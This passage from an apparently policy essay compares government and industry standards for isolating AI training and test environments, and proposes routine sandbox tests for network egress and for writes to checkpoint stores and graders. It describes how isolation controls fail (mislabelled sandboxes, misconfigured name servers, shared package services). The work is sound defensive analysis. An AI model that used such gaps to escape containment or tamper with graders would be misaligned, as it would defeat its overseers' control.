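| NCSC and CISA guidelines | "Appropriate segregation" | None specified | For imported models | Hashes once training ends | Documentation; security tests before release |
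| NSA guidance | Development zone for imported models | Firewall allow lists | Hardened containers or virtual machines | Hashes, signatures, scans for tampering | Outside tests of systems ready to deploy |
| NIST SP 800-218A | Where feasible | None specified | Isolation or containment, where feasible | Hashes and signatures for weights | Monitoring records |
| NIST SP 800-190 | Yes | Control of container traffic | Containers grouped by sensitivity | Signed images | Automated checks of settings |
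| ETSI EN 304 223 | Yes, with technical controls | None specified | None specified | Published hashes | Security tests before release |
| EU code of practice | Restricted access to weights | Limits on interfaces to weights | Sandboxes around models | Checks of data for tampering | Security reviews and simulated attacks |
| SB 53 | Developer decides | Developer decides | Developer decides | Developer decides, but must address modification | Published framework |
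| RAND, SL3 to SL5 | Yes, up to a fully isolated network | Output limits, in hardware from SL4 | Strict lists of allowed programs from SL4 | Frequent comparison with a clean copy of the software | Independent tests of each layer |
| Thiergart and colleagues, draft | Air-gapped network with enclaves | Physical bandwidth limit | Confined environments for AI-run experiments | Signed code; screening of data | Proof that only authorised code runs on the chips |

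### Who has to test the boundary?

The last column mixes records, which can show that a setting exists, with tests, which show whether it works. Amazon's six mislabelled sandboxes would have passed a check of their settings. Section 4.4.3 of NIST's container guide recommends automated checks of this sort. They detect a container that someone started in privileged mode, but not a firewall rule that never took effect.

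ETSI and the 2023 guidelines provide for security tests before a developer releases a model or system. A tester who attacks the finished chatbot learns little about whether one training job could have overwritten another's checkpoints. The NSA recommends outside penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, but again for a system about to go into service. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the mitigations against them, but not to have anyone attack its training cluster. Appendix 4.5 of the European code comes closer, covering outside security reviews and simulated attacks on a company's defences.

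Only RAND's levels include a separate test of each layer. From SL3, an organisation needs two security layers that should each hold even if everything else fails. Testers attack each one separately, and RAND counts the failure of either as a failure of the whole system. SL4 requires four such layers and SL5 requires eight. SL4 testing also includes automated and manual attempts to steal the weights. The test environments behind Anthropic's 2026 incidents relied largely on one layer, so they would not have reached SL3. These tests check whether weights can be taken out, so a laboratory worried about tampering would also have to try writing to the checkpoint store, the dataset snapshots and the grader.

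The tests also have to cover the shared services on a firewall's allow list, such as the package service in OpenAI's July 2026 incident.

### Outcome-based rules and specific ones

An outcome-based rule states what a developer must achieve, such as preventing unauthorised changes to weights, and lets the developer choose the method. Supporters can argue that methods quickly become outdated. In 2025, a rule requiring error-correcting memory on shared GPUs would have looked sufficient, but in 2026 researchers took control of a host with that memory switched on. Supporters can also argue that organisations differ. A rule requiring microVMs for all model-written code would have forced Amazon to rebuild its service and a university to buy new servers, though the university would have benefited much less if it knew all its users.

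A specific rule names the measure, so an engineer knows what to install and an inspector knows what to look for. A rule that requires "appropriate segregation" gives very little guidance to a laboratory with one part-time security engineer. RAND warns that organisations under flexible frameworks can form very different ideas of what robust security requires. These differences matter more when a company's security failure could harm the public than when the company bears its own losses. RAND also warns that detailed rules can draw attention away from an organisation's particular weaknesses.

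The European code combines the two by letting a company replace a listed measure with another that meets the same objective. Someone must then judge whether the replacement is as good, and the company will know far more about its own systems than the regulator does.

A better compromise might be to specify the tests and let the developer choose the isolation mechanism. Before each run, and after every change of settings, a program inside a rollout sandbox would try to reach an outside address, look up an outside domain name, connect to another sandbox, and write to the checkpoint store and the grader's files. The developer would keep the results. The rule would work equally well for containers, microVMs and separate clusters, and a small laboratory could write the program in a few days. These tests would have caught Amazon's mislabelled sandboxes and probably OpenAI's misconfigured name server.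 They would not have caught the unknown flaw in OpenAI's package service, so the largest developers would still need outsiders with time and inside knowledge to attack their systems.

These rules also need someone to enforce them. RAND has outlined four options for AI security: a government regime for high-risk developers, government authorisation of companies that sell to federal agencies, certification by an industry consortium, and self-regulation with more help from government. Under the first three, someone outside the company could ask to see the test results.
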